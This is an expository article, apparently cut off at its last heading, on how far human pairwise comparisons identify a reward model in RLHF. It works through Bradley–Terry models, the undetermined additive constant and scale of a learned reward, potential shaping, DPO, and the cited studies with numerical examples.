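# Identifiability of preferences in reward modelling from human comparisons

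## Comparison data, reward models and the meaning of identifiability

A reward model is a function, now usually a large neural network, that assigns a number to each output of an AI system. Developers fit it to human judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one", then train the system to produce outputs with high numbers. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that people want to use.

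In reward modelling, identifiability, a term from statistics, is the extent to which a person's comparisons could reveal her preferences if she made an unlimited number of them. Some features of her preferences can be determined exactly. Others remain ambiguous no matter how much data she provides, and have to be settled some other way, such as by a software convention or an assumption about how people choose.

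### From one label to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take their running example from PRISM, a data set of people's judgments on answers from many language models. A prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check. The labeler, the person who compares the outputs and says which is better, picks the second. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not how much better the labeler thought it was or why.

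Developers could instead ask people to mark each answer out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to text, found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparing answers also takes less skill than writing them. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

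Getting numbers out of such labels takes an assumption about how a choice comes about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α is the labeler's choice consistency, which measures how reliably her choices follow the difference in reward. If the two rewards are equal, she is equally likely to choose either answer. When α is large, she nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward, and when α is near zero, she chooses almost at random. Many papers leave α out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

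A labeler with α = 1 compares three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, which have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reward gap is 1 between A and B and also between B and C, so she picks A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and B over C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 2, so she picks A over C with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

When labelers rank several answers, the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, where each answer is chosen with probability proportional to exp(αr). The ranking A, B, C then has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, where 0.665 is the probability that A is chosen first from all three and 0.731 is the probability that B is then chosen over C. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

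Fitting the reward model means running this backwards. The developer looks for the function r under which the recorded choices are most probable, and so minimises, over all records, the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

where x is the prompt. A record in which the winner already scores 2 points more than the loser contributes 0.127 to this loss, and one in which it scores 2 points less contributes 2.127, so the fit works hardest on the choices it gets wrong. The function itself is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that puts out a single number. Behind the large network stands an old and simple piece of statistics, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies as the binary logit model of economists.

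The last stage trains a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and a language model is one, with prompts for situations and answers for actions. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy gives. In the second, π_ref is the starting model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. The KL coefficient λ sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy to the sort of answers on which the reward model is valid, and it preserves variety. In their tasks where the model continued a text in a given style and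 labelers judged only the style, it was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

The best policy π* is the starting model π_ref times exp(r/λ), divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z, and substituting that into the objective gives λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

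If the starting model gives A, B and C a third each and λ = 1, the trained policy gives them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A larger λ would hold the three closer to a third. Rawat mentions a Bayesian reading, in which the starting model is the prior over answers and the reward is the evidence. Real training only approximates the formula, since nobody can sum over every possible answer, but it describes where the training leads if it succeeds. (Notation varies a good deal here. Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, Liu and colleagues write τ, and the latter use β for what stands above as α.)

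Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula to train a policy directly on comparisons. Because it expresses the reward through the policy, they could substitute the policy into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and needed no separate reward model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* treats their method, DPO, as one of several interchangeable optimisers in a loop that now runs through many rounds of feedback. Removing the separate reward model changes little for identifiability. Liu and colleagues note that DPO still assumes a single latent reward and the same curve from reward differences to choices, so whatever comparisons leave undetermined under that model remains undetermined when the policy represents the reward.

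### Longer tasks

Labelers also compare the behaviour of robots, game players and software agents, which act many times before they finish. In reinforcement learning, a state is the agent's situation at a given moment. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a partial trajectory stops before the task ends. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less. The value of a state is the reward expected from there onwards, given beliefs about what will happen, including how the agent will act. If a game gives 1 point for certain and then 4 or 0 with even odds, its return is either 5 or 1, and the value of its opening state is 3.

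When a labeler compares two trajectories, researchers commonly assume that the Bradley–Terry formula holds with returns in place of r(A) and r(B). The simplest case is a single answer to a single prompt, with one state, one action and a return equal to the reward. An answer can also be divided into steps, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and Rawat therefore describes each answer as a trajectory.

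### Where the choice models come from

The idea that variable choices reveal a hidden scale is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each of two items makes an impression that varies from moment to moment, and that a person chooses the item whose impression is stronger at the time. If the variation follows the normal distribution, the choice probabilities follow the normal curve. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options, which extended it to choices from larger sets. The economist Daniel McFadden derived it from utility maximisation in the 1970s. In his model, people always choose the option with the highest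 utility, but the analyst cannot observe part of that utility. If the unobserved part follows the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the same formula results. Rawat traces the development from McFadden through economists' models of sequential choice to DPO.

### Preference, stated preference and belief

Much of McFadden's work was about travel, where a commuter who chooses the bus has to ride it. A labeler doesn't have to act on the answer she chooses, and if it is bad advice, someone else will bear the consequences. Her choice is a stated preference, meaning one expressed in answer to a question rather than shown by an act whose consequences she bears. Economists have long argued about how much even such acts reveal about preferences. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choice and preference are different things.

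A preference, in the ordinary sense, is which of two outcomes a person would rather have if she knew what each of them was. A belief is what she thinks is true about an output, its origin or its consequences. A label depends on both. In the PRISM example, someone who thinks that Jacob Zuma is still in office may well mark the other answer as better, though she may want correct answers just as much as the person who marked Ramaphosa.

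Suppose two labelers see the same pair of answers to a question about the dose of a medicine. One answer gives a figure with confidence, and the other gives a different figure and hedges. The first labeler picks the confident answer because she thinks its figure is correct, and she would change her mind if a reliable reference gave the other figure. The second labeler doesn't know which figure is right and picks the confident answer because he likes its tone, so the reference would not change his choice. Both choices produce the same record, and the likelihood above treats them alike. But if the confident answer's figure turns out to be wrong, only a reward model that learned from the first labeler should lower that answer's score.

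Lambert credits the philosopher Frank Ramsey's *Truth and Probability* with the first attempt to quantify preference and belief together. The standard reward model combines the two in a single number, which also has to reflect honesty, tone, length and taste. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a summarising model that learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries even to human-written reference summaries. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the labels expressed a belief about which summaries could be trusted, but the model learned it as a preference for copying. Whether enough comparisons could separate belief from preference is a different and deceptively hard question.

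### What it means for a reward to be identifiable

A feature of the reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes such data as infinite and exhaustive samples, meaning that the labeler judges every pair an unlimited number of times. In the example, her choices would then reveal the frequencies 0.731 and 0.881 to any number of decimals. Given the Bradley–Terry model and α = 1, the developer can calculate the reward gaps from these frequencies. The logarithm of 0.731/0.269 is 1, so A is worth exactly 1 more than B. The gaps are therefore identifiable, but the rewards themselves are not, because rewards of 12, 11 and 10 predict the same choices as 2, 1 and 0.

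Reward models also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with this, and the remedies differ.

Estimation error comes from having too little data. After 100 comparisons of A with B, the estimated difference in reward between them has a standard error of about 0.23; after 10,000, it is 0.023. Ziegler and colleagues measured the effect of limited data by replacing the human with a classifier of positive and negative reviews, so that they knew the true reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to this mock labeler, they could train a policy nearly as well as with direct access to the reward. An identification gap does not shrink with more data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which covers the related problem of inferring a reward from observed behaviour, attributes the gap to the model itself, not to the particular estimator.

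Misspecification means that the assumed model of choice is wrong. If a labeler picks A over B with probability 0.731 and B over C with the same probability, Bradley–Terry implies that she picks A over C with probability 0.881. If she actually does so only 80 percent of the time, no set of three rewards reproduces all three frequencies, and the fitted rewards can only approximate them. More data of the same kind would reduce the sampling error in the fitted rewards but would not remove this mismatch.

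A reward model generalises poorly when it performs well on answers like those in its training data but badly on others. Training the policy makes this likely because it shifts the policy towards answers that the labelers have not yet seen. On one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the policy's outputs as it changed. Labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries 71 percent of the time over those of a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the starting model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, collecting comparisons throughout training made no difference.

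The border between generalisation and identification is not always sharp. Suppose that labelers compare A with B indefinitely but never see C. These comparisons determine that the gap between A and B is 1, but they leave C's reward unidentified, so any value the network gives it is an extrapolation. If the network happens to give C its true reward of 0, the policy worked out above chooses C 9 percent of the time. If the network gives it 5, the policy chooses C 94 percent of the time. A few comparisons that include C would remove this ambiguity, which is why theorists usually assume exhaustive comparisons and ask what remains unidentified even then.

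Even unlimited comparison data leaves a set of reward functions that fit it equally well. Theorists often describe this set by its ambiguity, meaning the changes to a reward function that leave every choice probability the same. Recent work tends to accept the set as the real object of learning. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on choosing which comparisons to ask for, claims only to recover some reward function in the same set as the labeler's true one.

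Whether this matters depends on what the members of the set do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned the question into a test. Write f(R) for the unlimited data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) for the thing the developer wants to compute from it, such as a trained policy. The data are good enough for that purpose if, for any two reward functions,

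f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Any two rewards that are indistinguishable given the data must lead to the same behaviour. If they do, the developer can use whichever one the software returns. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also first finds the class of rewards that give the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold.

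For the same data, the answer can depend on g. A developer needs only the order of A, B and C to pick the best one, but she needs the sizes of the reward gaps to train a policy with a KL penalty, because they enter the exponential in the optimal policy. A change of environment can also matter. Skalse and colleagues studied rewards that are inferred from an agent's behaviour and can depend on the state that follows an action. They proved that two such reward functions can agree perfectly in the training environment yet differ almost without limit wherever the same actions have different effects in the deployment environment.

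Papers define identifiability differently. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if its data suffice to infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, so their definition already takes behaviour into account. Skalse and colleagues would call the same reward partially identifiable and add that the remaining ambiguity is harmless for computing an optimal policy. Their usage is safer, because reward models have other uses. The constant difference between rewards of 12, 11 and 10 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 does not affect a policy trained with a KL penalty on single answers, because Z(x) absorbs it. The unit in which the gaps are measured is also undetermined when α is unknown, but changing it leaves that policy the same only if λ changes with it.

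## The missing zero point of a learned reward

Comparisons fix the gaps between rewards but not their level, so rewards of 7, 6 and 5 for the answers A, B and C are the same finding as 2, 1 and 0. The added number can also differ from prompt to prompt. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c can be any function of the prompt alone. Then

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

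so every choice probability stays as it was. Rankings don't help, because in the Plackett–Luce model adding c(x) multiplies every answer's exp(αr) by the same factor, which cancels.

If α is known and labelers compare every pair of responses, their choices determine every difference in reward within a prompt, leaving only this additive constant undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. That function can take a different value at each prompt, so a data set with 50,000 prompts leaves 50,000 constants undetermined.

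### Which answers the comparisons connect

There are so many constants because of which pairs the labelers see. Draw a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that someone has compared. Each line gives a reward gap, and the gaps add up along a path. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C, even if nobody has compared A with C. (How many labels a given graph needs is a separate matter.)

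*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this picture to test whether any scores fit the choices. Scores fit only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop, and they are then unique up to an additive constant. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For the labeler in the earlier example who picks A over C only 80 percent of the time, the last term is −1.39, so the loop sums to 0.61 and no scores fit her choices.

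If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own constant. Suppose labelers compare A, B and C with one another, and D with E, and D's reward comes out 1 higher than E's. Rewards of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the five answers fit these choices as well as 2, 1, 0, 11 and 10 do, but D is as good as B under the first set and far better than A under the second. Comparisons of C with D will settle this, while more comparisons inside the two pieces never will. In RLHF, labelers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the answers to each prompt x form a separate piece with its own constant c(x).

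With finite data, even a connected graph may not give a finite reward estimate. Suppose A has won all ten of its comparisons with B. A reward gap of 2 gives each of these records a loss of 0.127, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067 and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. A wider gap always fits better, so the estimated gap grows without limit. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford published the condition that rules this out: however one divides the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A finite best estimate then exists and is unique up to a constant.

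An unbeaten answer is strictly a problem of estimation rather than identifiability. If A's true score is 1 above B's, A wins ten comparisons in a row about 4 percent of the time, but with more comparisons it will eventually lose one. Unbeaten answers are common in a typical preference data set, because a prompt with two answers and one label has a winner that has never lost. The scores stay finite in practice because one network scores all the answers and training stops before the gaps grow without limit.

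### Choosing a zero

The developer needs a normalisation to give an answer a definite score. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores sum to zero, which turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and −1. Another common choice is to set the reward of some reference answer, such as a refusal, to zero.

Within one prompt, the choice of zero point is only a convention. If the developer compares scores between prompts, each choice implies a claim about how good the answers are. Setting the mean to zero assumes that the answers to every prompt are equally good on average, so a good answer scores lower when the other answers to its prompt are also good. The score also depends on which answers are in the set. If a fourth answer with a reward of −3 joins A, B and C, A's centred score rises from 1 to 2, although A is no better than before.

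Using a fixed reference answer avoids that problem but amounts to claiming that the reference is equally good for every prompt. A refusal, for example, is useless when someone asks how to boil an egg but may be the best answer when someone asks for help with a burglary. Comparisons within prompts can't confirm or refute either claim.

### Why the constant drops out of RLHF

For training on single answers, the choice of zero makes no difference to the best policy. Adding c(x) to every answer's reward raises the average reward by c(x) whatever the policy does, because its probabilities always sum to one. The formula for the best policy shows the same thing:

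π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) · exp(c(x)/λ) / Σ [π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/λ) · exp(c(x)/λ)],

where the sum runs over all answers y′. The factor exp(c(x)/λ) appears in every term and cancels. In the earlier example with λ = 1, moving from (2, 1, 0) to (7, 6, 5) raises Z(x) from 3.70 to 549 but leaves the policy's probabilities exactly as they were.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) depends on this cancellation. Writing the reward in terms of the policy leaves a term λ log Z(x), which is a serious obstacle, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But the term depends only on the prompt, so it is just another c(x), and it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy's own probabilities:

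−log σ(λ log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − λ log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)]).

DPO would not work in this form if comparisons fixed the zero point. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, leaving out Z(x) loses no generality, because every class of equivalent rewards has a member of the form λ log(π/π_ref). In effect, DPO normalises the reward by subtracting λ log Z(x), which gives A, B and C scores of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. These scores measure how much training has raised or lowered each answer's probability, so three excellent answers to one prompt can have the same scores as three terrible answers to another.

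The cancellation is exact for the best policy, but a training run only approaches that policy, using rewards for a limited sample of answers. A large constant makes the estimated updates noisier, and Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier projects normalised rewards to a mean of zero to reduce the variance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, lists "reward centering", which it describes as subtracting a running mean, among its remedies. A running mean is one number for all prompts, so subtracting it removes a constant that the prompts share but leaves the differences between prompts.

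When developers normalise rewards over a batch of different prompts, these differences can let an arbitrary constant on one prompt weaken the training signal for all of them. Suppose a batch has three answers to each of two prompts. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 for both prompts, but the reward model scores the second set at 12, 11 and 10. The training code subtracts the batch mean of 6 and divides by the standard deviation of 5.07, which shrinks the gap between neighbouring answers from 1 to 0.20. Without the offset, the standard deviation would have been 0.82 and the gap would have grown to 1.22. If λ stays at 1, the best policy now gives A a probability of 0.40 at both prompts, instead of 0.72. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, avoids this by sampling several answers to each prompt and subtracting the mean reward for that prompt.

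### Scores compared across prompts

Developers also use reward models outside policy training, for example to filter data or block bad answers, where the constant no longer cancels. With a threshold of 4, a filter would discard A, B and C if their scores were 2, 1 and 0, but keep all three if the scores were 7, 6 and 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) similarly argues that safety gates need a separate calibration step because a raw score is not the probability that an answer is correct.

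The training loss does not constrain c(x), but a trained network still gives it some value, which is not necessarily noise. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts from the HelpSteer data set, with four answers to each prompt and one annotator's helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, for each answer. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30 percent with the highest raw scores from a reward model. Across six open reward models, the selected answers had mean ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

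Centring the scores, by subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt, left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But it made the selected answers worse for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The largest drop came from a model trained on pairwise preferences, so even that model's offsets carried information about which prompts had better answers. Centring removed this information by treating all prompts as equally well answered. The offsets were likely informative because one network scores all prompts, so features that help an answer win comparisons at one prompt also raise scores at others.

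The learned offsets were still far from ideal. For each model, a better distribution of the selected answers across prompts could have gained another 0.36 to 0.48 points, while ranking errors within prompts lost only about 0.04. Improving the offsets requires information that the comparisons lack. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on the human ratings, some with each prompt's mean rating included and others with only the differences within prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained with the means selected answers rated 0.118 points higher. The models trained without them ordered slightly more pairs of answers to the same prompt correctly (76.1 percent against 75.3), so a typical benchmark, which compares answers within prompts, would have favoured the worse filter.

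### Whole trajectories and potential shaping

In RLHF on single answers, the constant is harmless partly because the policy does not influence which prompt comes next. An agent that takes many actions influences which states it reaches, so where the constants are attached matters more.

Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains open when labelers compare full trajectories without limit, assuming Bradley–Terry choices with a known α and a known discount factor γ, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much. The return of every trajectory that can occur is fixed up to one shared constant. The rewards of the individual steps are much less constrained. They can change by any potential shaping of the form

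R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. The potential Φ is a function that gives each state a number. It has to be zero in states where the task is over, and it must have the same value k in all starting states. The first step of a trajectory adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and so do all the later ones, which leaves only −Φ(s₀) = −k. Every return falls by k, and no choice probability changes. If labelers compare only trajectories with the same starting state, Φ can also differ between starting states, which is c(x) again with the starting state in place of the prompt.

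Suppose a robot moves from its starting point to a hallway and then to its goal, earning rewards of 0 and 10 with no discounting. Shaping these rewards with a potential of 8 in the hallway and 0 in the other two states changes them to 8 and 2. The return is still 10, so a labeler who judges whole trips cannot tell the two versions apart. A developer who used the step rewards to judge which step mattered most would pick the second step in the original version and the first step in the shaped one.

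Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. After shaping, it becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action available in the hallway is worth 8 less than before, so their ranking stays the same. This result holds in any environment, whereas the ambiguity described earlier for rewards inferred from behaviour can become harmful when actions have different effects. Skalse and colleagues showed that the result also holds for policies trained with a bonus for randomness, which is closely related to the KL penalty.

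The original and shaped rewards can lead to different behaviour when the discount factor changes. Suppose the robot can also take a side door straight to the goal for a reward of 6. Without discounting, the hallway is better under both rewards. If the developer trains the robot with γ = 0.5, the original rewards make the hallway worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot takes the door. The shaped rewards make the hallway worth 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 9, so the robot takes the hallway.

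Richer comparisons would remove even this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues proved that if labelers compare partial trajectories of every length, including a single step against no step at all, their choices determine the reward of every possible step exactly. But researchers usually show labelers segments of equal length, which leaves the reward's zero point undetermined, a more dangerous ambiguity.

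### The constant on every step

Adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds nc to the return of every n-step segment, so the difference between any two segments of equal length stays the same. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that even unlimited comparisons of equal-length segments therefore cannot determine c. This does no harm if every run of the task has the same length, because all returns change by the same amount. If the agent can finish early, c also changes how much it gains or loses by continuing, which can reverse the purpose of the task.

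In an example maze, each step on clear floor earns −1 and each step through a puddle earns −3. The exit is four clear steps away. A labeler with α = 1 compares two-step segments. The table shows the effect of learning a reward that is 2 too high on every step.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step on clear floor | −1 | +1 |
| Step through a puddle | −3 | −1 |
| Probability of choosing two clear steps over one clear step and one puddle | 0.881 | 0.881 |
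| Return for leaving in four clear steps | −4 | +4 |
| Return for circling on clear floor for 100 steps, then leaving | −104 | +104 |

The learned reward predicts the labeler's choices perfectly, but its best policy is never to leave, whereas the best policy under the true reward is to leave as quickly as possible. This mismatch remains with discounting. With γ = 0.9, circling forever is worth 10 under the learned reward, while leaving in four steps is worth 3.44.

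In a task that never ends, the same constant would be harmless because it is a form of potential shaping. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds exactly c to each step. This equivalence fails when the task has an exit, because the potential must be zero at the exit.

Comparisons between runs of different lengths would expose the error. If one run leaves in four clear steps and another takes six, a labeler will choose the shorter with probability 0.881, but the learned reward assigns that probability to the longer. Many researchers have instead made every run the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem with the free constant is part of the reason.

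*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes another remedy: continue the run after the exit with steps whose reward is fixed at zero, and include these steps in the segments. A three-step segment can then contain one clear step out of the maze and two steps of waiting. Its true return is −1, against −3 for three clear steps inside. Under the learned reward the returns are +1 and +3, so the model now predicts the wrong preference, and training can correct it.

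In their simulations, this moved the learned function in the right direction but often left some bias for or against finishing. The simulated labelers judged segments by regret, meaning how far each fell short of the best possible play, but the learning algorithm assumed they judged by total reward. The direction of the bias depended on the total reward of loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. The agent gains by repeating a loop forever if its total is positive, and moves to end the episode if every loop has a negative total.

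Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared a policy trained with the learned function as its reward to one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to the function cannot affect the second policy. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The researchers could not say what determines that sign in a learned reward, and they warned designers not to rely on it.

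## Preference strength and the scale of a learned reward

Besides leaving the level of the rewards unidentified, comparisons do not identify the size of the gaps between them, because a gap affects choices only through its product with the labeler's choice consistency, α. Suppose one labeler values answer A at 1 more than answer B and has an α of 2, while another values A at 2 more than B and has an α of 1. Both pick A with probability σ(2) = 0.881. The first labeler may care less about the difference but read the answers more closely, and repeating the comparison would not reveal this.

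For any positive number k, replacing r with kr and α with α/k leaves α(r(A) − r(B)) unchanged for every pair, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Rankings don't help determine k either, because the Plackett–Luce model uses the same product.

Ratios of gaps do survive, provided α stays the same from one choice to the next. A labeler who picks A over B with probability 0.731 and A over C with probability 0.881 has log odds of 1 and 2, so her gap between A and C is twice her gap between A and B, whatever α is. A reward learned from her is like a temperature scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit disagree about the zero and about the size of a degree, but they agree that one rise was twice another. (If she never wavers, even the ratios are lost, because every gap then gives an answer that always wins.)

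For one labeler with a constant α, the choice of reward unit is only a convention. The lack of a common unit becomes a problem when someone compares or adds reward gaps inferred from choices with different values of α.

### Conventions for the unit

Researchers fix the unit in several ways, and each makes different quantities comparable. The first two rows of the table use the labeler with log odds of 1 both between A and B and between B and C. The third uses a labeler whose log odds are 3 times the difference in helpfulness plus the difference in brevity.

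| Convention | Result | What it makes comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Unit noise (α = 1) | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | How predictable choices are |
| Best outcome 1, worst outcome 0 | Rewards 1, 0.5, 0 and α = 2 | Consistency, if the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone |
| Weights sum to one | Weights 0.75 and 0.25 and α = 4 | Trade-offs between the features |

Papers that leave α out of the formula set the noise scale to 1, so one unit of reward is the gap at which a labeler chooses the better answer 73.1 percent of the time. The learned reward gap between the same two answers is therefore wider when the labelers are more careful.

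Fixing the endpoints suits a researcher who wants to measure α. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fixes the ends of the utility scale, then uses α to measure how closely a decision maker's choices follow expected utility. The choices determine only the products of α and the utility differences, so any estimate of α is relative to the spread of the utilities. Adding an answer D to the example, 8 points below C in the old units, rescales the utilities of A, B, C and D to 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The estimate of α rises from 2 to 10, although the labeler is no more careful than before.

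In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer from a user's choices how she weighs several known rewards. The weights sum to one, and a separate temperature, 1/α, accounts for the overall size of the coefficients. A second user with coefficients of 6 and 2 has the same weights as the user in the table, 0.75 and 0.25, but twice the α. The weights still depend on the units of the rewards. If helpfulness were scored out of 100 instead of 10, its coefficient would fall from 3 to 0.3 and its weight from 0.75 to 0.23. Shen and colleagues therefore standardise each reward first, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated on separate data.

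### When consistency varies

Any of these conventions works as long as one α covers all the data. Otherwise, a difference in α can be mistaken for a difference in preferences. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that every estimated coefficient in a logit model is multiplied by the scale of its data set, which is α in the present notation. In consumer choice, for example, if one group of shoppers has a larger estimated coefficient on price than another, it may care more about price or choose more consistently.

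Their test lets the two data sets have different scales and asks whether the coefficients otherwise agree. Coefficients of 3 and 1 in one group and 6 and 2 in the other pass, because the second pair is twice the first. Coefficients of 6 and 1 in the second group would fail, which would show that the groups want different things. When the data pass, a researcher can report that the second group is twice as consistent, but only by assuming that proportional coefficients mean equal preferences. People who cared twice as much about everything would produce the same data. (Comparing the strength of different people's preferences raises further problems when their labels are pooled.)

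Consistency can also differ between prompts. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write the choice probability as σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B))/q(x)), where q(x) = 1/α is the noise at prompt x. Multiplying the rewards and the noise at any one prompt by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. A data set with 50,000 prompts therefore leaves 50,000 reward units undetermined, one per prompt, as well as 50,000 zero points.

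For example, a recipe request and a request for a mathematical proof might each have a better answer worth 1 more than the worse one. Recipes are easy to judge, so α is 2 and labelers pick the better one with probability 0.881. Proofs are hard to check, so α is 0.5 and the probability is 0.622. A reward model fitted with unit noise learns gaps of 2 and 0.5. The learned gap is four times as large for recipes as for proofs, only because labelers found recipes easier to compare.

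If α can differ from pair to pair, choices no longer determine the ratios between reward differences either. No set of rewards with a constant α fits the labeler from the earlier example, who picks A over C only 80 percent of the time. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit her choices if α is 0.69 for that pair and 1 for the others, perhaps because A and C are long answers with different strengths. But rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit just as well with other values of α, so her choices determine only the order of the rewards.

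Economists have tried to measure this kind of difficulty from choice frequencies, usually by pooling many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows how easily pooling misleads them. In an experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61 percent. If choice frequencies depended only on utility gaps, the last figure would have to exceed 84 percent. One explanation is that a chocolate bar is hard to compare with fruit snacks. Another is that people have different tastes:

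- 58 percent rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks;
- 23 percent rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's;
- 16 percent rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat;
- 3 percent rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

This population reproduces all three figures even if nobody hesitates. Si built a statistical test that allows for such differences and applied it to the snack data and to judgments of image similarity. In both, differences between people explained the pattern better than difficulty did. The model based on those differences fitted more of the real data and ruled out more randomly generated data, so its better fit did not come from being more permissive.

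Some choice patterns can be explained only if some pairs are harder to compare than others. If A beats B 90 percent of the time and B beats C 90 percent of the time, but A beats C only 60 percent of the time, a mixture of tastes cannot explain the pattern. Among people who choose without noise, at most 10 percent prefer B to A and at most 10 percent prefer C to B, so at least 80 percent must prefer A to C. Si's result also rules out mixtures of noisy choosers whose noise depends only on utility gaps.

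Language models offer an unusual check because an experimenter sets part of their noise directly. A language model scores each possible next token, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks among them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments by producing a single token. They could read the scores directly from models whose internals are open, rather than estimating them from choices, but they still had to assume that the factor converting utility into scores stays constant across prompts. The order of the options was fairly stable, but adding a clearly inferior third investment could change the strength of preference between the other two, so knowing the noise exactly does not guarantee a stable unit of preference strength.

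### The scale in RLHF

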